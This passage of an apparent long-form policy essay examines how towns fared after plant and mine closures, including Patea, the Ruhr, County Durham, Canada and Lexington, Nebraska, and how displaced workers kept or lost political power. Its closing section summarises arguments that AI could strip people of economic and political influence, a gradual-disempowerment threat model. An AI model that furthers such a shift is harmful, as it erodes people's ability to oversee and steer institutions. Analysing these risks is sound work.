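However, a town that is "back on trend" has not necessarily recovered what it lost. Grimes and Young drew each town's trend through the whole period from 1981 to 2006, so the trend includes some of the damage from the closure. They also had only one census from before the Patea closure, which isn't enough to show whether the town was already declining. It may well have been, since about half of its young people had moved away in the previous 20 years.

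The closures also hit Patea much harder than Whakatu. About 520 of the workers laid off in Patea lived in the town, equal to 26% of its population, compared with about 64 in Whakatu, or 7%. So Whakatu had less to recover from, regardless of its location. Its recovery is also weak evidence of how its laid-off workers fared, because almost all of them lived elsewhere, mostly in Hastings and Napier. According to Grimes and Young, very few could find new work.

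House prices did not fall noticeably in either town relative to the comparison areas, although Glaeser and Gyourko's work on American cities would predict a steep drop in Patea. One possible reason is that cheap houses attracted retired people from elsewhere, whose pensions did not depend on the plant, and the number of residents over 65 did rise after the closure. A moderate fall could also have gone undetected because few houses changed hands each year. The value of residential land in Patea did drop sharply, presumably because nobody expected to build there again.

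By these measures, Lexington, Nebraska, looks more like Patea than Whakatu. Its nearest city, Kearney, has about 34,000 people and is roughly 35 miles away. A motorway connects them, which makes commuting easier, but Kearney is too small to employ thousands of former meatpackers.

### Is location the whole explanation?

Firms near a closed plant can hire some of its workers or move into its market. Vom Berge and Schmillen (2023), in *Effects of mass layoffs on local employment*, found that within a year of a German mass layoff, other employers in the same municipality offset about a quarter of the lost jobs. After a layoff of 1,000 people, the municipality would have about 750 fewer jobs, a job multiplier of 0.75. Most of the offsetting jobs were within a kilometre of the layoff, and the study found little sign of any outside the municipality.

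This supports the idea that other employers nearby matter, but it doesn't explain Whakatu very well, because Hastings is seven kilometres away. The two studies also differ in that the German one counts jobs where people work, while the New Zealand census counts workers where they live. Whakatu could recover as a place to live without gaining many workplaces, and its new economic purpose may simply have been to house people who worked in the city.

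People stay in some places for reasons other than distance. Behrens, Drabo and Mayneris (2021), in *Cultural and public services as factors of city resilience*, studied 154 Canadian urban areas between 2001 and 2017. They predicted each area's losses from how the same industries were doing in the United States, to separate the effect of plant closures from other local problems. On average, an area that lost an extra 10% of its manufacturing jobs through large closures saw its population grow by about 5 percentage points less over 15 years.

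In areas with the most jobs in health and education, the same extra loss reduced growth by less than 2 points, compared with about 10 points elsewhere. Behrens and colleagues accounted for each area's distance from a big city, so location alone does not explain the difference. Jobs in health and education also did not fall measurably after the closures, probably because governments pay for most of them, so a hospital or college, unlike a shop, can keep a town going.

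But the areas with many health and education jobs also grew more slowly to begin with. Together, the two estimates imply that these areas did better than others only if they lost more than about 36% of their manufacturing jobs. Canada as a whole lost about 33% through large closures, and at that rate the two groups would have grown about equally fast. So a hospital or college seems to protect a town from a severe loss more than it helps the town grow. The estimates are also less certain than their margins of error suggest, because Behrens and colleagues calculated those margins from only four groups of areas.

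Areas with many arts and recreation jobs also kept more of their residents. But closures reduced employment in arts and recreation, so a town that opens a museum after its plant closes may struggle to get the same benefit. Each of the Canadian areas also had at least 10,000 people at its core, five times the population of Patea.

### What did it take to change the Ruhr?

The Ruhr, in western Germany, is the best-known attempt to give a coal region a new economy. In 1957 its mines employed nearly half a million people. The last mine closed in December 2018, so the transition took about 60 years, and the government deliberately slowed it.

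Most of the money, well over €100 billion, went on keeping mines open. In 2007, German hard coal received around €2.5 billion in subsidies and employed some 33,000 miners, which works out at roughly €75,000 per job. That year, politicians, the mining company and the union agreed to end the subsidies by 2018 without compulsory redundancies. Many miners retired at around 50, which spared them the losses that British miners suffered. The money delayed the closures but did not in itself create work for the miners' children.

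Governments also built things that could outlast the mines. The Ruhr had no university until Bochum's opened in 1965. Dortmund, Essen and Duisburg soon had universities too, and the region now has more than 200,000 students. Planners cleaned up the river Emscher, which had been an open sewer, and turned collieries and steelworks into parks and museums. Most of the region's jobs are now in services.

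New factories were less reliable. In 1962, Opel opened a car plant in Bochum on the site of an old colliery. The plant employed about 20,000 people at its peak and closed in 2014. Nokia had received public subsidies, but it closed its Bochum phone factory in 2008 and moved production to Romania. The mining companies had made it harder to attract a wider range of employers, because they owned much of the land and for years refused to sell it to firms that might compete for their workers.

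In the European coal regions that Fritzsche studied, including West Germany's, the overall employment rate recovered but men's did not. Unemployment in the Ruhr is still well above the German average, and Gelsenkirchen has one of the highest rates in the country. The Ruhr's workers may have done better than the region itself, since the younger workers studied in *Spillover Effects of Mass Layoffs* made up for lost local jobs by moving.

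The Ruhr is hard to copy because it has about five million people in a continuous band of cities, in the middle of one of Europe's richest areas. A displaced miner in Bochum could look for work in a dozen cities without moving. We also can't tell how much the spending achieved, because we have no similar region that got no help for comparison.

### Why extra revenue did little for Polish mining towns

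In 1998, Poland passed a law to help 73 mining municipalities replace their mines. It gave them a larger share of income tax and let them borrow cheaply for up to 80% of an investment's cost. Mining companies that were closing down had to cooperate in handing over the assets they no longer needed.

Winkler found that when a mine closed, towns' own revenue rose by about 5% and their transfers from other levels of government by about 6%, mostly in the year of the closure alone. But their investment spending did not measurably change, and they appear to have hardly used the cheap loans. The clearest increase was in benefits for families with children, which rose by about 5%, or about $17 per resident at 2016 levels.

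The fall in men's employment is evidence about towns that had slightly more money for benefits. With only $17 a head, they were unlikely to replace a coal mine, so the result doesn't show what heavy investment would have done. The long-run fall of 8 percentage points is also less certain than the initial 3, because Winkler could not check whether the towns would have followed similar paths over 21 years.

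Hardly anyone moved away after a closure, either, and the working-age population did not measurably fall. In the early 2000s, a little over 10% of Poles had moved house in the previous five years, compared with about a third of Americans. When people don't move and wages don't fall, most of the loss takes the form of lower employment.

### Russia's single-industry towns

For a time, Russia's government mostly protected the old employers. In June 2009, residents of Pikalyovo, a town of about 20,000 near St Petersburg, blocked a main road because its three linked factories had shut down and owed them wages. Vladimir Putin, then prime minister, flew in and publicly made the owners agree to restart them. Workers got their back pay almost at once, but the town still depended on the same factories.

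Later policy aimed to bring in new employers. The government ranked the official monotowns by how close they were to a crisis, and in 2014 it set up a fund that paid for almost all the roads, power lines and pipes a new investor needed. Many monotowns also became special zones where new firms paid very little profit tax and made social contributions of 7.6% of wages instead of 30%. To qualify, a firm could not do most of its business with the town's main employer, which was sensible because a firm that did would probably close along with it.

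In 2016 Russia began a national programme to create 230,000 jobs outside the main employers within about two years. Officials reported beating this target, but the government ended the programme early, in 2019, and state auditors criticised its results. The number of new jobs was a poor measure of success because it left out the jobs that were lost. If a town gains 500 jobs at a food factory and loses 800 at its steelworks, officials can report 500 new jobs while 300 fewer people are working. Some of the 500 might also have appeared without the tax breaks.

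Many monotowns have a harder problem than Patea's. Soviet planners built them near ore or timber, sometimes in the far north, and a tax break doesn't make a remote town cheaper to reach or heat.

### How Lowell recovered

Lowell, Massachusetts, did not gain a new economic purpose until several decades after its textile mills left. Its population fell from about 113,000 in 1920 to about 92,000 in 1980. Unemployment fell from around 13% in the mid-1970s to about 3% by the late 1980s.

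In 1978 Congress made Lowell's old mills and canals a national historical park, which brought public money for restoring buildings that many people had wanted to demolish. Around the same time, the computer company Wang Laboratories moved its headquarters to the city, where it employed thousands of people. Wang probably did more than the park to lower unemployment in the 1980s, although the park gets much of the credit for the recovery. The whole state was also booming.

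Then Wang went bankrupt in 1992, and Lowell briefly seemed to have lost its main employer for a second time. Wang's office towers, which had cost about $60 million to build, sold at auction for $525,000. But Lowell did not go back to where it had been in the 1970s. It had a state university and a large hospital, and it was about 25 miles from Boston. New tenants filled the towers within a few years. Immigrants had also moved in, including one of the largest Cambodian communities in the United States, and by 2020 the city had more people than in 1920.

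Lawrence, another old textile city, is about ten miles from Lowell and just as close to Boston, but it has remained one of the poorest cities in Massachusetts. Being near a big city therefore isn't enough to revive a town. Lowell's university may explain part of the difference, which would fit the Canadian results, but with only two cities to compare, this is little more than a guess.

Most of the people who lost their mill jobs had died or retired by the time Lowell recovered. Gary, West Virginia, has not recovered. Singh reports that it had 772 residents in 2020, and that less than a third of people in the surrounding county were in the labour force. Gary shrank as people left, without any government deciding to close it, and nobody offered to help those who stayed to leave.

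### The villages that County Durham gave up on

In 1951, the county council of Durham, in north-east England, adopted a development plan that sorted the county's settlements into four categories. The lowest, Category D, contained 114 of the 357 settlements (Bennett School, 2022), most of them mining villages. The council would allow no new development in Category D settlements and expected them to disappear as their houses wore out. A revised plan in 1964 raised their number to 121. In 1972, a minister told Parliament that no other English county council had adopted similar principles (Hansard, 1972).

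The plan had an economic argument. Pits were closing, and the council wanted to gather people into larger places that could offer new industries "compact labour pools" and give residents better services. A village with 300 households could not support much of a school or clinic. Some of the thinking behind the plan was much uglier. *Condemned to die* (Snowdon, 1979) quotes a 1940 thesis claiming that the best people had already left and that inbreeding among the rest would produce more "inferior stock". The thesis's author later said that planning officers had quoted it at length to support their plan.

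Snowdon saw all this from an unusual position, as the district council official who ran the clearances around Bishop Auckland. The people making the decisions often did not understand them. Few district councillors had a chance to read the full plan, and their officers' summary said there was no proposal to demolish any village. The leader of the Labour group, who also sat on the county council, recalled that nobody had told them the plan meant no new building. In 1954 the district council adopted a scheme for 250 new houses in Witton Park, one of the condemned villages, and the county refused permission. Labour controlled both councils, and a Conservative motion to withdraw the district's support for the plan lost by 16 votes to 3.

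The council told residents it would rehouse them. For tenants of damp and crowded houses, a modern council house was often an improvement. But the waiting list was long, so people in Witton Park spent years among half-demolished terraces, as *New plans old methods county durham* (2025) describes. Owners could fare much worse, because if officials judged a house unfit to live in, the law normally entitled its owner only to the value of the cleared site. The owner of a house worth £800 on a plot worth £50 might get £50, plus a supplement if the house was well maintained. Parliament later made compensation more generous for owner-occupiers.

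The authorities demolished nearly 2,300 houses around Bishop Auckland alone before the district changed course in the late 1960s, but very few of the villages disappeared completely. Residents' campaigns against the policy and a change in political control of the district council helped to end it. Redhills' *The story of category D villages and LYR*, from the miners' heritage centre in Durham, dates the end of the policy to 1977 and slightly overstates the case in describing the previous 26 years as a time without any investment. Snowdon documents terraces in the village of Binchester that were renovated in 1972 and 1973, although an earlier regional plan had argued that there was no point in rebuilding there.

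Houses at High Escomb were on the demolition list from 1951 to 1977 but had been renovated by 1978, so some of the demolished houses could probably have been saved. The planners had also warned that without the policy, the villages would become "mere dormitories". That turned out to be a fairly good future for a village without a pit, because as more people bought cars, a former miner's cottage within reach of Durham or Darlington became a reasonable place to live, much like a house in Whakatu.

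The policy's own effect on the villages' populations is harder to judge, because the council chose places it already expected to decline, and they would probably have shrunk anyway. But the label must have made things worse, because few people will buy a house, open a shop or repair a roof in a village the council has said it will let die. Pattison, who studied the opposition through old newspaper reports, suggests that the policy influenced planners and residents until fairly recently. In 2025, residents of the former pit village of Horden were campaigning against new plans to demolish houses, arguing that the houses could be renovated.

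### Closing a town in Canada

Canada has closed towns much more quickly. Gagnon, an iron-mining town in northern Quebec, opened in 1960 and had about 4,000 people at its peak. A company majority-owned by Quebec's state-owned steelmaker ran the town's last mine. It stopped production in the mid-1980s, and the town closed in 1985. Crews demolished almost everything, including the houses, the school and the hospital, and a highway now runs along the former main street.

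Gagnon was hundreds of kilometres from the nearest city and had no obvious use without iron ore. It was also only 25 years old, so most of the adults had grown up elsewhere and may have found it easier to leave than families who had lived in a Durham village for generations. Closing the town spared residents years in a half-empty place, but it also meant that nobody could stay, even at their own expense.

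Residents sometimes want their town to close. Murdochville, also in Quebec, lost its copper mine in 1999 and its smelter in 2002. That year about two-thirds of voters supported closing the town, hoping for compensation that would let them start again elsewhere. The province refused and offered help with new businesses instead. Murdochville now has wind farms, some tourism and about 600 people, compared with several thousand when the mine was busy.

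Newfoundland and Labrador lets residents of small, remote communities vote on whether to relocate. Little Bay Islands was a fishing community whose main employer, a crab-processing plant, closed around 2010. Under the province's rules, at least 90% of permanent residents had to vote to leave, and the province had to expect to save more on services such as ferries and electricity than it paid out. A vote in 2015 narrowly missed the threshold. In 2019 all the voters chose to leave. Households received at least C$250,000 each, and the province cut off the power on the last day of the year. Residents kept the right to use their houses without services, and one couple stayed.

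This is a much fairer way to close a place than Category D, but it only works on a small scale. About 50 people lived in Little Bay Islands. A town the size of Lexington might have roughly 3,500 households, and offering each of them C$250,000 would cost C$875 million. If the province saved C$20 million a year on services, it would need almost 44 years to recover the money. The savings would probably be smaller, since most residents would need schools and hospitals wherever they moved. A 90% threshold also lets a few people block a deal that nearly everyone else wants.

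Mining companies in Canada now often avoid the problem by flying workers in for a few weeks at a time instead of building towns. When the ore runs out, the workers lose their jobs but keep their homes, schools and neighbours. But they spend long periods away from their families, and people who already live near the mine may get fewer of the jobs and less of the spending.

### Help the place or help people move?

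The main argument for helping people instead of places is that public money should go to those who have lost something, wherever they live. Subsidies for a town may go to landowners, or to newcomers who take the new jobs, as happened in the American areas that competed with Chinese imports. Grants for moving would also reach more people. If a town spends $10 million to attract an employer with 100 jobs and 60 of them go to jobless residents, it spends about $167,000 per jobless resident hired. If it gives jobless residents $20,000 each to move, the same $10 million helps 500 people. Even if half of them would have moved without the money, the grants still produce 250 additional moves at $40,000 each.

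That comparison leaves out the people who stay, who may benefit from a new employer but not from a relocation grant they can't use. It also depends on there being jobs where people move. When many towns lose their employers at the same time, those who move may just face more competition for work.

A job can also do more good in a struggling town than in a prosperous one, because the person hired is more likely to have been unemployed. A government that has to put a hospital, college or tax office somewhere therefore has good reason to consider a town that has lost its plant. It has less reason to pay a factory to come, as Opel's departure from Bochum shows. In either case, the new employer has to be able to operate in the town without permanent support.

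Grimes and Young instead conclude that governments should encourage large plants to open near cities, so that a closure does less harm. *How do mass lay-offs affect regional economies?* partly supports this, since it found larger employment losses in rural regions. But a mine has to be where the ore is, and a slaughterhouse benefits from being near the cattle. The advice also comes too late for existing towns. Some of these could benefit more from a faster bus or train to the nearest city than from a new factory.

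That won't help a place like Gagnon, and trying to revive a town with no realistic prospects can trap people who believe the promises. If a government has decided to stop investing, it should say so early and pay owners what their houses were worth before the announcement. The couple with a $100,000 mortgage on a house now worth $70,000 could sell it for the $120,000 they paid, clear the debt and leave with $20,000. County Durham instead announced the decline of the villages in a plan that few people read, and owners of condemned houses could be left with little more than the value of the land.

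## How do these communities vote, and does anyone need their votes?

Labour controlled the council that condemned County Durham's mining villages, and most miners voted Labour. Residents keep their votes after a closure, because the right to vote doesn't depend on being economically necessary. But they may stop voting, and parties may not need the votes of those who continue enough to offer them anything in return.

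### Half as many ballots in Dawson County

Dawson County held a primary election on 12 May 2026, less than four months after Tyson stopped slaughtering cattle in Lexington. According to Nebraska Public Media's *Tyson plant closure hindered voter turnout in Dawson County primary election* (2026), fewer than 2,400 people voted, compared with more than 4,600 in the 2022 primary. Turnout fell from about 34% of registered voters to less than 19%.

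Josie Gatti Schafer, a researcher at the University of Nebraska Omaha, thought the voters might have moved away. About a quarter of the workforce had lost their jobs, and she estimated that half the county's workforce or population might have left, counting families. That would be close to the 48% fall in ballots.

The match is probably a coincidence. The county has a large foreign-born population, and residents who aren't citizens can't vote, so their departure would shrink the population without reducing the number of ballots. Some families were also still waiting for the school year to end before leaving. Voter registration had fallen by only 2%, from 13,111 in Dawson County, Nebraska's *Summary Results Report* (2024) to 12,853 in Dawson County, Nebraska's *Summary Results Report* (2026). Officials are often slow to remove people who move away from the rolls, so the real loss was probably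 larger, but it was unlikely to be anywhere near half.

Turnout also fell statewide, to about 27%, compared with 33% in 2022, a figure given in News From The States' *Douglas County adds 10,600 last-minute early voting ballots to Nebraska primary totals*. Neighboring Lincoln County is a better comparison because its 2022 turnout matched Dawson's at 34%, according to Lincoln County, Nebraska's *Summary Results Report* (2022).

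| County | Ballots, 2022 primary | Ballots, 2026 primary | Change | Turnout, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dawson | about 4,600 | 2,389 | −48% | 18.6% |
| Lincoln | 8,070 | 5,938 | −26% | 25.7% |
| Dakota | 1,565 | 1,593 | +2% | 15.3% |

Lincoln County, Nebraska's *Primary 26 Election Summary Results* (2026) shows a 26% fall in ballots. If Dawson's ballots had fallen by the same percentage, about 3,400 people would have voted there. About 1,000 fewer did, so a little under half of the drop needs a local explanation. That estimate depends on comparing Dawson with Lincoln, though. In Dakota County, which also had a large Tyson beef plant, ballots rose slightly between Dakota County, Nebraska's *Summary Results Report* (2022) and Dakota County, Nebraska's *Summary Results Report* (2026), so by that comparison the whole drop in Dawson looks local. But Dakota's turnout was even lower than Dawson's,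 so low turnout in a meatpacking county is not by itself a sign that a plant has closed.

Departures probably explain only part of the 1,000-ballot gap. At the 2022 turnout of 34%, about 2,900 registered voters would have had to leave by May to explain all of it. Tyson laid off 3,212 people, but some of them were not citizens or lived in other counties.

Michaela Arndt, the county clerk, pointed out that the 2022 primaries had more contested races. Jim Pillen won the Republican nomination for governor that year by only about 4 percentage points, while in 2026 he took three-quarters of the Republican vote in Dawson County. But Lincoln County's voters had the same uncompetitive race for governor, so comparing the two counties already accounts for it. Local races could still make a difference. The Gothenburg Leader's *Dawson County Voters Align With Statewide Choices* mentions only one, for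 a seat on the power district board, but the official results also include a five-way race for mayor of Cozad. Lexington had no city race, and two candidates ran for two seats on the hospital board.

Gatti Schafer also suggested that people who stayed had become disengaged. The party figures are consistent with this but don't prove it. In Dawson County, 24% of registered Republicans voted and only 14% of Democrats. In Lincoln County and Buffalo County (Buffalo County, Nebraska, *Election Summary Results Report*, 2026), around 30% of Democrats voted, a slightly higher rate than among Republicans. Tyson families may have been more likely to be Democrats, but Dawson's Democrats may also have voted less than their neighbours before the closure.

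### Lexington replaces its mayor

In the November election, Lexington's voters replaced two city council incumbents, including the mayor, John Fagot, with Lizbeth Lopez and Handy Marin Diaz (Kennedy, 2026, *Lopez, Marin Diaz oust Lexington Mayor John Fagot from office*). The new council then chose Jeremy Roberts as mayor (Kennedy, 2026, *New Lexington City Council members sworn in, elect Jeremy Roberts as mayor*).

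Voters may have been reacting to how the council handled the closure, or they may have had other reasons. The new council can decide what to do with the land the city bought from Tyson, but it can't make the company sell the packing plant.

The closure also came up in the 2026 US Senate race. Dan Osborn, an independent and former union president, called for new industries to support the affected communities (Mohler, in *Senate candidate Dan Osborn addresses Tyson crisis*). Osborn lost to the Republican incumbent, Pete Ricketts, by 43,660 votes statewide. In Osborn's 2024 Senate race, 5,556 people in Dawson County voted for the Republican. If that many voters had switched from Ricketts to Osborn in 2026, the gap would have shrunk by 11,112 votes, or about a quarter. Neither candidate needed to win over Dawson County in particular, although a promise made there might also appeal to voters in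 other farming towns.

### Did job losses change which party people chose?

Dawson County voters gave Donald Trump 74% of their presidential vote in 2024, when the Tyson plant was still running. A large Republican majority there in 2026 would therefore be little evidence of how the closure affected voting.

A town's vote can also shift because people leave, even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose 600 residents vote for one party and 400 for another. If 50 of the first group and 200 of the second move away, the first party's share rises from 60% to 73%. Such moves can distort studies that compare places, although few people moved in response to the shocks economists have studied most.

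Autor, Dorn, Hanson and colleagues (2020), in *Importing Political Polarization?*, compared American areas that faced more and less competition from Chinese imports. They isolated the effect of that competition using the same method as the later study of where workers went. Areas that faced more competition became more likely to elect Republicans to Congress and shifted towards Republican presidential candidates, beginning well before Trump ran for office.

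The average combines two different shifts. Exposed counties with a white majority became more likely to elect conservative Republicans, while those where most people belonged to ethnic minorities became more likely to elect liberal Democrats. Both became less likely to elect moderate Democrats.

In a separate note on the 2016 election, Autor and his co-authors estimated that Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania would have voted Democratic if Chinese import competition had grown half as much. Trump won those three states by about 78,000 votes in total, so even a small effect could have changed the result. The estimate assumes that nothing else about the election would have changed, which is a strong assumption because Trump might have campaigned differently in a country with more factories.

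In *Gone for Good*, Baccini and Weymouth (2021) combined county records of manufacturing layoffs with results from the 2008, 2012 and 2016 presidential elections and surveys of individual voters. Because local conditions might affect both layoffs and votes, they predicted each county's layoffs from national trends and its initial mix of jobs. White voters were more likely to vote Republican where layoffs were high, while Black voters there were more likely to vote Democratic. White respondents were also more likely to link local factory losses to national decline.

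Black and white voters moved in different directions, which suggests they were not only punishing whoever was in office for a bad economy. Baccini and Weymouth argue that losing factories threatened white workers' status as well as their income, and that some of them turned to candidates they expected to defend that status. The split could also have arisen because few Black voters supported Republicans to begin with, so those who wanted more help from the government had an obvious party to turn to.

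Fetzer (2019), in *Did Austerity Cause Brexit?*, studied the loss of benefits rather than jobs. The British government cut welfare spending from 2010, and the annual loss ranged from about £180 per working-age adult in the City of London to more than £900 in Blackpool, a seaside town. Former coalfields also lost heavily because so many people there claimed incapacity benefits.

Fetzer compared how districts voted before and after the cuts, and followed individuals in a long-running survey. In districts with an average loss, the UK Independence Party (UKIP), which campaigned to leave the European Union, gained between 3.5 and 11.9 percentage points more than in districts with little exposure, depending on the election. Fetzer calculated that without the cuts, support for leaving in the 2016 referendum could have been at least 6 points lower, which would have been enough to reverse the result,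 since Leave won with 51.9%.

The estimate for UKIP is more convincing than the one for the referendum, because someone who switched from the Conservatives to UKIP after losing benefits may have wanted to leave the European Union all along. In that case, the cuts changed the party that person supported but not how they voted in the 2016 referendum.

Economic loss better explains when and where votes changed. Fetzer found that people changed their political views after the government cut their benefits, though their race and nationality had stayed the same. Group identity better explains which party gained, since the politics of white and Black Americans diverged after similar losses. Neither fully explains the vote in a place like Dawson County, which was already strongly Republican when its plant was hiring.

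### How the British miners lost their power to strike

Residents used to be able to put pressure on a government by stopping work as well as by voting. British coal miners won a large pay rise in 1972 by striking until power stations ran short of fuel. When they threatened the electricity supply again in the winter of 1973–74, the Conservative government put much of industry on a three-day week, called an election and lost. In 1981 Margaret Thatcher's government backed down over pit closures because it was not ready for a strike.

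By 1984 the government was ready for a strike. It had built up large stocks of coal at the power stations, many of which could burn oil instead. In March the National Coal Board, the state company that owned the mines, announced plans to close about 20 pits and cut 20,000 jobs. Most miners went on strike for almost a year, then returned to work without an agreement.

Suppose power stations burn 1.6 million tonnes of coal a week and have 24 million in stock. If all supplies stop, the power goes out after 15 weeks. If working pits still deliver 600,000 tonnes a week and oil replaces another 600,000, the stock shrinks by only 400,000 tonnes a week and lasts for 60 weeks, which is longer than most families can go without wages.

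Another weakness of a strike against closures is that it withholds work the employer has already decided it doesn't want. If a pit spends £60 to produce a tonne of coal that sells for £45, the Coal Board saves £15 for every tonne the strikers refuse to dig. Men at threatened pits could hurt the Coal Board only if men at profitable pits stopped work too. Most miners in Nottinghamshire carried on working. Their pits were more productive, so they had less reason to fear closure, and they objected that their union had called the strike without a national ballot.

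The most dangerous moment for the government came in the autumn of 1984. In late September the pit deputies, the officials in charge of safety underground, also voted by a large majority to strike. No mine could legally operate without them, so their strike would have stopped the Nottinghamshire pits too. In October, shortly before they were due to walk out, the deputies called the strike off in return for a new procedure for reviewing closures. A small group of workers whom the industry still needed had won a concession within weeks, although the procedure did little to save the pits.

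Coal still generated most of Britain's electricity in 1984, but by then the government could do without most of the miners for a year and was willing to spend billions of pounds to do so. Nigel Lawson, the finance minister, called the money a worthwhile investment.

The miners' votes did not worry the government much either, because the Conservatives had a majority of 144 seats and most mining constituencies were safely Labour. Eight years later, in October 1992, the government announced that it would close 31 of the 50 remaining pits, including some in Nottinghamshire whose miners had worked through the strike. Its majority was by then only 21, which made threats of rebellion from its own MPs more serious. After those threats and a public outcry, it suspended most of the closures and ordered a review. Most of the pits still closed within a few years because there was no market for their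 coal.

### Why American coal still mattered

Coal regions kept much more political weight in the United States. West Virginia had more than 100,000 miners in 1950 and around 15,000 in 2000. That year George W. Bush won the state, which Republicans had carried in only three presidential elections since 1932. Bush won the electoral college, which chooses the president, by 271 votes to 266, so Al Gore would have become president if he had won West Virginia's five votes.

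West Virginia's influence depended on electoral rules and on how close national elections were. Each state has two senators regardless of population, so West Virginia's 1.8 million people have as many as California's 39 million. As people left the state, its House seats fell from six in the 1950s to two, but it still has as many Senate votes as it did when the mines were fully staffed.

In 2021 and 2022 the Senate was evenly divided, and Democrats could pass little without Joe Manchin of West Virginia. Manchin blocked a plan to pay electricity companies for using more clean energy and penalise those that moved too slowly. The climate law he eventually supported made permanent a higher tax on coal that funds benefits for miners disabled by black lung. Senators from coal states had also helped rescue the miners' pensions in 2019.

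These successes didn't bring back many jobs. Trump promised in 2016 to put miners back to work, and his administration loosened rules on coal mines and power stations. But there were fewer coal miners when he left office in 2021 than when he arrived, partly because natural gas was cheap and the pandemic had cut demand for electricity.

It is also hard to tell how much of this influence came from the miners. Mine owners gave money to candidates, and looser pollution rules helped the owners whether or not they hired anyone. Voters who had never worked underground could still see coal as part of who they were. A politician who defends coal may be responding to any of these groups. The pensions and black lung benefits are better evidence of the miners' own influence, because the money went to miners.

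### Spain's deal with its miners

Spain had close to 100,000 coal miners in the mid-twentieth century. In 2012, when only a few thousand were left, a conservative government sharply cut the industry's subsidies. Miners went on strike for about two months and marched to Madrid, but the government did not restore the subsidies.

In 2018 a new Socialist government took a different approach. European rules required mines that depended on subsidies to close by the end of the year, and more than 1,000 workers stood to lose their jobs. In October the government agreed terms with the unions and mining companies that included early retirement for older miners, retraining for younger ones, and work restoring the land. It also promised the mining regions about €250 million over the following decade.

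Bolet, Green and González-Eguino (2023), in *How to Get Coal Country to Vote for Climate Policy*, tested how the deal affected the Socialists' vote in the 2019 national election. The party's share rose 1.8 percentage points more in coal-mining municipalities than in others, which amounts to 90 extra votes in a town with 5,000 voters.

To check that the comparison was fair, Bolet and colleagues ran placebo tests, which look for an effect where there shouldn't be one, and repeated the analysis using each municipality's distance from a coal mine. They also interviewed people involved in the deal. According to *Political costs of phasing out coal may be fewer than expected*, the tests and interviews suggest that the unions' support caused the gain. This makes sense, since most voters would not read the agreement, but many would know whether the miners' union had signed it.

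The Socialists did well to avoid losing votes in places where they were closing the main industry. But the election came only months after the agreement, before voters could know whether the promised new jobs would follow. The deal was also unusually easy to make. The mines were losing money and had to close anyway, so the companies had little to gain by resisting. And so few miners remained that the government could afford to treat them well. A similar offer to Britain's miners in the early 1980s would have cost far more, because there were many more of them.

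### When can votes replace the power to strike?

People's bargaining power as workers depends on what the other side loses when they stop working, while their bargaining power as voters depends on whether their votes could change who governs. Suppose two regions each have 20,000 former miners, and a party could win 6,000 of their votes in either region by promising better pensions. Without the promise, the party expects to lose by 100,000 votes in the first region and by 5,000 in the second. It has a strong reason to make the promise in the second region and hardly any in the first, even if the first region's miners are poorer.

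Parties can neglect voters who would never switch, just as they can neglect regions where elections are never close. Britain's former coalfields elected Labour MPs for decades, so Labour could take them for granted and the Conservatives had little reason to compete for them. That changed in 2019, when the Conservatives won several old mining seats, including Bishop Auckland in County Durham, which had never had a Conservative MP.

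Both parties then had a reason to address an old grievance over the miners' pension fund. Since 1994 the government had guaranteed the fund in return for half of any surplus, and had received billions of pounds. Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to change this arrangement, and won back many coalfield seats, including Bishop Auckland. A few months later it gave the fund's £1.5 billion reserve to about 112,000 former miners, raising their pensions by 32%. Ministers might have done this without the contest for those seats, but earlier governments of both parties had kept the money.

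The British, American and Spanish miners all had more success getting money than saving jobs. A government can pay a pension as long as it can raise taxes or borrow, and the cost falls as the pensioners die. Keeping an unprofitable mine open costs money every year and may only postpone the closure. The miners also had unions that could agree on a demand, tell members which politicians supported it, and keep asking for years. A town whose residents are equally angry but unorganised may vote out one mayor after another without getting anything from a national government.

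People who can't vote can't use elections to make up for the bargaining power they lose when a plant closes. A Lexington meatpacker who was not a citizen had no vote in the November election. That worker could have helped stop the production line while Tyson needed it running, but lost the power to strike when the plant closed.

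## How far does the comparison with AI hold?

The Lexington meatpackers could look for work in other packing towns, and the rest of the country still needed human labour. AI could in principle end both that need and the chance of finding work elsewhere. Two groups of researchers argue that governments and companies would then lose much of their reason to look after people, just as employers lost theirs in towns whose plants closed.

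### Why institutions might stop investing in people

In the essay series The Intelligence Curse, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that powerful organisations look after people, even without caring about them, because people make them money and can remove them from power. A government funded by income tax benefits from good schools because educated workers earn more and pay more tax. A company that can't find enough programmers offers high salaries, free meals and even a laundry service.

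Drago and Laine then imagine artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any job better and more cheaply than a person. Companies would have no reason to hire people. Governments would get their revenue from AI companies instead of workers, so they would gain nothing by educating workers or keeping them healthy. Many parents would still want a human teacher for their children, but that would not keep schools open if nobody had a reason to fund them.

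*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) makes a similar argument about two kinds of influence. People influence institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy, and unintentionally because institutions can't run without them. A government has to worry that soldiers will refuse an order to fire on a crowd, and it can collect taxes cheaply only if most people pay willingly. Kulveit and colleagues think this unintended influence may matter more than voting, and that people underestimate it because no society has ever been without it.

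The two accounts differ over who would end up in charge. Drago and Laine mostly expect it to be the people who own or govern the AI. Kulveit and colleagues think even those people could lose control, because a company whose managers insist on making every decision would lose business to one that leaves decisions to faster AI systems. This could happen without any AI system disobeying anyone. People might stay comfortable but have little say over what the economy produces, like retired miners living on a pension that others can cut. In a worse outcome, AI businesses would outbid people for land and energy, leaving them unable to afford necessities.

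Neither group treats this as inevitable. Drago and Laine accept that cultures and institutions can resist incentives for a long time, but they expect incentives to shape societies in the long run. One of their examples is the change from bronze weapons to iron. Bronze was scarce, so a small elite of chariot warriors could dominate the battlefield. Iron could equip whole armies, and power spread to more people. Examples like this are easy to find after the fact, so modern oil states are a better test.

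### Are oil states a good guide?

A rentier state gets its income from a natural resource instead of from taxes on its citizens. Oil can bring in a lot of money while employing few people, so a rentier government has less to gain from educating its population. Drago and Laine expect AI to have the same effect on a larger scale, partly because AI, unlike oil, can't run out.

But oil states have treated their people very differently from one another. *From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog, 2023) compares Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Each received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same ruler since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell only from 263 to 109.

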